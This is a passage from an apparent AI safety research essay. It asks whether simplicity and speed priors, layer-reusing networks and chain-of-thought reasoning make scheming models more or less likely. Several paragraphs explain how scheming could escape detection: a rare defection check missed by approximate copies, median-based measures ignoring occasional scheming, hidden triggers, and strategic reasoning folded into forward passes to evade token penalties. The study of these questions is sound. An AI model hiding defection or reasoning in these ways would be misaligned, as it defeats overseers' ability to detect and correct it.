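The term with k and L accounts for the instructions on how often to repeat each block. Running time matters because we would learn little about the network itself from a very short program that took far longer to run. But the saving is almost entirely in length. Each layer of DINOv2 has about seven million weights, so replacing 12 layers with two saves about 70 million weights, or more than a billion bits at 16 bits per weight. A forward pass of 10^11 steps adds less than 37 bits.

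The experiment produced approximate copies, so the proof, which covers exact ones, does not apply to them. A short program for an approximate copy does not limit the complexity of the original, because reproducing the original exactly would also require a list of corrections. The copy was also less faithful on other tasks, such as labelling the parts of a scene, where the two-block copy scored 39.6, against 47.5 for the original and 44.6 for a smaller model in the same family. Each block in the copy also receives a signal indicating which layer to imitate, so the repetitions are not quite identical.

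The result also does not show that training favours programs of low Levin complexity. Jacobs and colleagues found that their method reconstructs untrained vision transformers even better than trained ones, so some of the repetition comes from the architecture. The repetition also increased when they randomly skipped layers during training, and reconstruction quality fell once a network began to overfit.

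Approximate copying matters especially for scheming. The substitute matches the original on average over natural images, so it could lack a computation that runs on one input in a million without visibly affecting the score. The missing part might be noise, or it might be the check for a chance to defect. But if a network really does reuse its layers, it can do more reasoning without a longer description, which makes it more like the programs in the running example than a circuit.

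### Written reasoning makes running time variable again

A language model of fixed size can vary in running time because it runs one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can pass a line of thought through up to a million layers in sequence, using the same weights for each token.

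When a network can run for many passes, program length and running time can again vary separately. Strategic reasoning that would not fit into a single pass can spread over many, and it need not constrain any extra weights if the model can already reason in text.

Pass defined a version of Levin complexity for language models that applies to a network of fixed size. It adds the logarithm of thinking time to an output's description length. The language model takes the place of the universal machine, and the program is the string of random bits that determines which tokens the model chooses. Pass proves that the description length is within two bits of the length of the shortest such string that forces the model to produce the output. The analyst chooses how to weigh time, and in Pass's main example writing one token counts as much as reading 32.

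Suppose a model has a 2^(-40) chance of writing a certain proof immediately, 2^(-12) after 1,000 tokens of thinking and 2^(-10) after 8,000. If time is the number of tokens written, including 500 for the proof, then description length plus the base-2 logarithm of time comes to about 49.0, 22.6 and 23.1 bits. Thinking for 1,000 tokens gives the lowest total of the three, because the further 7,000 tokens reduce the description by two bits but add 2.5 bits of time.

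Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity can be estimated without a search over programs by anyone with access to the model's token probabilities. It gives length plus log time a precise meaning for a network of fixed size. Under this measure, 100 tokens of strategic reasoning on top of 10,000 add only 0.014 bits, as in the running example.

But Pass designed the measure to value prompts, not as a prior over models. It compares outputs of one model with fixed weights, and it does not count the weights. The direct and strategic programs would be two different sets of weights, and therefore two different reference machines. Comparing the measure's values on the two machines shows which outputs each can easily produce, but not which set of weights training would find.

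The measure can also overlook rare behaviour. It takes the median over many runs of thinking, so a model that schemed in one run out of a thousand would get the same figure as one that never did. Pass notes that a single token in a prompt can make a long output more likely by hundreds of bits, but measuring the effect of a hidden trigger this way requires knowing both the trigger and the output.

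### Which predictions carry over

The predictions of Levin complexity and Schmidhuber's speed prior do not carry over to a single forward pass, because every candidate takes the same time. If strategic reasoning fits into the pass, it incurs no time penalty, and candidates are compared only by description length, as under K^t.

The prediction against strategic reasoning from circuit size also applies to a network of fixed size if two assumptions hold. Training must find solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and strategic reasoning must need more weights of its own than it saves by replacing the trainers' aim with a simpler goal. Random sampling and training agree well enough in small classifiers to make the first assumption reasonable there. Nobody has tested the second by counting the weights for any schemer. If the reasoning instead runs on planning circuits that the task already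 requires, it can save more weights than it adds. The prediction then favours the shorter strategic program again, with a strength that depends on a.

The prediction from circuit depth applies to a fixed-size network only if the reasoning must finish before the task begins and the task needs nearly all of the network's layers.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the effect on strategic programs depends on how training limits or penalises tokens. A limit of 12,000 tokens does not separate a direct program that writes 10,000 from a strategic one that writes 10,100. If developers instead subtract a small amount of reward for every token, the strategic program loses a little reward in every episode, which, like a loss of accuracy, could eventually outweigh a 20-bit advantage in program length. A model would avoid this penalty if it did the strategic reasoning within the forward passes for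 tokens it was writing anyway.
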